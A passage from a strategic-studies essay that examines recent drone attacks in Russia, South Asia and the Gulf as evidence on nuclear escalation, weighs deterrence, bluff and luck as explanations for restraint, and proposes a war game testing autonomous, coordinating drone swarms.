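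Spider's Web resembled both conditions but did not clearly meet either. The drones took off inside Russia, so they did not cross the border in flight. They hit aircraft in Russia's nuclear forces, but losing ten or even 40 bombers did not take away Russia's ability to retaliate, because it still had roughly 300 land-based long-range missiles and about a dozen missile submarines. Even when a condition is met, the doctrine only allows Russia to consider nuclear use, so holding back did not break any promise.

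Putin told Trump by phone on 4 June that Russia would have to respond. Two days later, Russia attacked Ukraine with 407 drones and 45 missiles, according to the Ukrainian air force. Russia's defence ministry called the attack a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". On 9 June Russia launched 479 drones, a record at the time.

These attacks killed people and did a lot of damage, but it is hard to tell how much of this was retaliation, because the visible response was more of the war Russia was already fighting. Russia had sent 472 drones the night before Spider's Web, in a larger attack than the one it later described as a response. Its negotiators also went to planned talks with Ukraine in Istanbul on 2 June.

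Before Spider's Web, Ukrainian drones had also struck the bomber base at Engels in December 2022 and damaged a radar at Armavir, part of Russia's nuclear warning system, in May 2024. The attack on the radar is closer to Johnson's fear about weapons that blind a nuclear power. Russia did not answer either attack with nuclear weapons.

This record counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which an attack on any part of a nuclear force could cause a rapid nuclear response. It does not test the stronger version, in which a state believes it is about to lose nearly everything it could retaliate with. Russia was far from that point, but a small nuclear power might be close to it if it had one submarine at sea, or 50 missile trucks under constant watch.

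### India, Pakistan and Iran

In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, used large numbers of drones against each other. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April. India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places on the night of 8 May, many of them probably to test India's air defences. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones, including Israeli-made Harops, which can circle an area before diving on a target such as a radar. Some Harops can home in on radar signals by themselves, so they may have had engagement autonomy, but neither government gave evidence that the other's drones coordinated with one another.

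Drones served as Lin-Greenberg's rungs here, letting each side hit back or probe the other's defences without risking a pilot over enemy territory. But the fighting escalated, and by 10 May both countries were attacking air bases with missiles, including a Pakistani base close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages the country's nuclear weapons. They agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

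The drones could have delayed the missile attacks by giving leaders a milder option for two days, or brought them closer by exposing air defences and keeping both sides on alert. The order of events fits either explanation. The effect of the drones is also hard to separate from that of the 7 May air battle, which involved crewed aircraft, or from diplomatic pressure by the United States and others.

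The Iranian drone attacks of 2026 are weaker evidence on escalation. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and it sent its Shaheds and ballistic missiles against American forces and Gulf states during a war already under way. The attacks used up interceptors, but the United States did not respond with nuclear weapons. It had little reason to, because its nuclear forces were not in danger and it could already bomb Iran with conventional weapons. The case shows that a nuclear arsenal does not deter a weaker opponent from sending drones once a war has begun. As in the other cases, the drones are not known to have coordinated with one another.

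### Deterrence, bluff or luck

This restraint may show that nuclear deterrence still works. Russia, India and Pakistan all avoided steps that might have led to a nuclear exchange, and their opponents limited what they attacked. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but Moscow had to consider how the United States and its allies would react to a nuclear strike. If deterrence does still work, swarms would upset the strategic balance only if they threatened a state's ability to retaliate, and judging by the models, submarines are very hard to threaten in this way.

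A less comforting reading is that nuclear threats are hollow. Russia had warned of nuclear use many times, but Ukraine kept attacking and little happened beyond the conventional war. Pakistan's nuclear arsenal did not stop India from striking the country. In 1999, as Schwartz and Horowitz recount, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the new situation, but India fought back.

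Both readings can be right, but about different threats. Schwartz and Horowitz describe research which finds that nuclear weapons are useful for self-defence but poor tools for blackmail. A threat to retaliate with nuclear weapons for the destruction of a capital may be entirely believable, while a threat to use them over an attack on ten bombers is not. Nobody knows exactly where between these cases the threat stops being believable. If each restrained response persuades attackers that the next target is also safe to hit, they may eventually hit one that brings nuclear retaliation.

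The third possibility is luck, which is hard to dismiss with so few cases. If Spider's Web, the fighting between India and Pakistan, and the Iranian attacks each had a one in ten chance of leading to nuclear use, there would still be a 73% chance that none of them did. Adding the attacks on Engels and Armavir at the same odds lowers this only to 59%. No government would knowingly accept a one in ten risk of nuclear war, but five cases without nuclear use are not enough to rule out a risk that high. Three of the five also come from the same war, so together they are less informative than five separate crises would be.

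Luck can include having the right person on duty. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false and did not report it to his superiors. If similar judgements helped to control any of the recent crises, the public record may not show them for decades.

The deterrence reading has the most support for attacks like these, because in each case the nuclear-armed state could see that it was still able to retaliate. That gave it a good reason for restraint that did not depend on luck. But a state would not have that reason in the cases that worry Johnson most.

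### Two swarms that have never met

War games can present players with a carefully designed crisis, but the players know that nobody will die if they are wrong. Lin-Greenberg warns that this may make them more willing to take risks than they would be in reality. His players were also mostly military personnel advising a commander, whereas elected leaders might give more weight to public opinion. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment did involve MPs, but they answered a survey and did not have to manage a crisis.

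Neither the games described here nor the real attacks set two autonomous swarms against each other while people on both sides tried to keep control. Both sides in RAND's game had autonomous systems, but the account of it does not distinguish coordinated groups from other machines. Altmann and Sauer's scenario, in which two swarms start shooting before anyone can stop them, therefore remains untested.

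A game based on Lin-Greenberg's method could test it. Each side would have 50 drones in every version, so that numbers could not explain the result. The researchers would vary only whether the drones coordinated and whether they needed human approval to attack, which gives four versions. Playing each version five times, with two teams of four players per game, would need 160 people. About that many officers answered his survey, but the players would have to attend in person. Each team would also have to write its swarm's rules without seeing the other team's.
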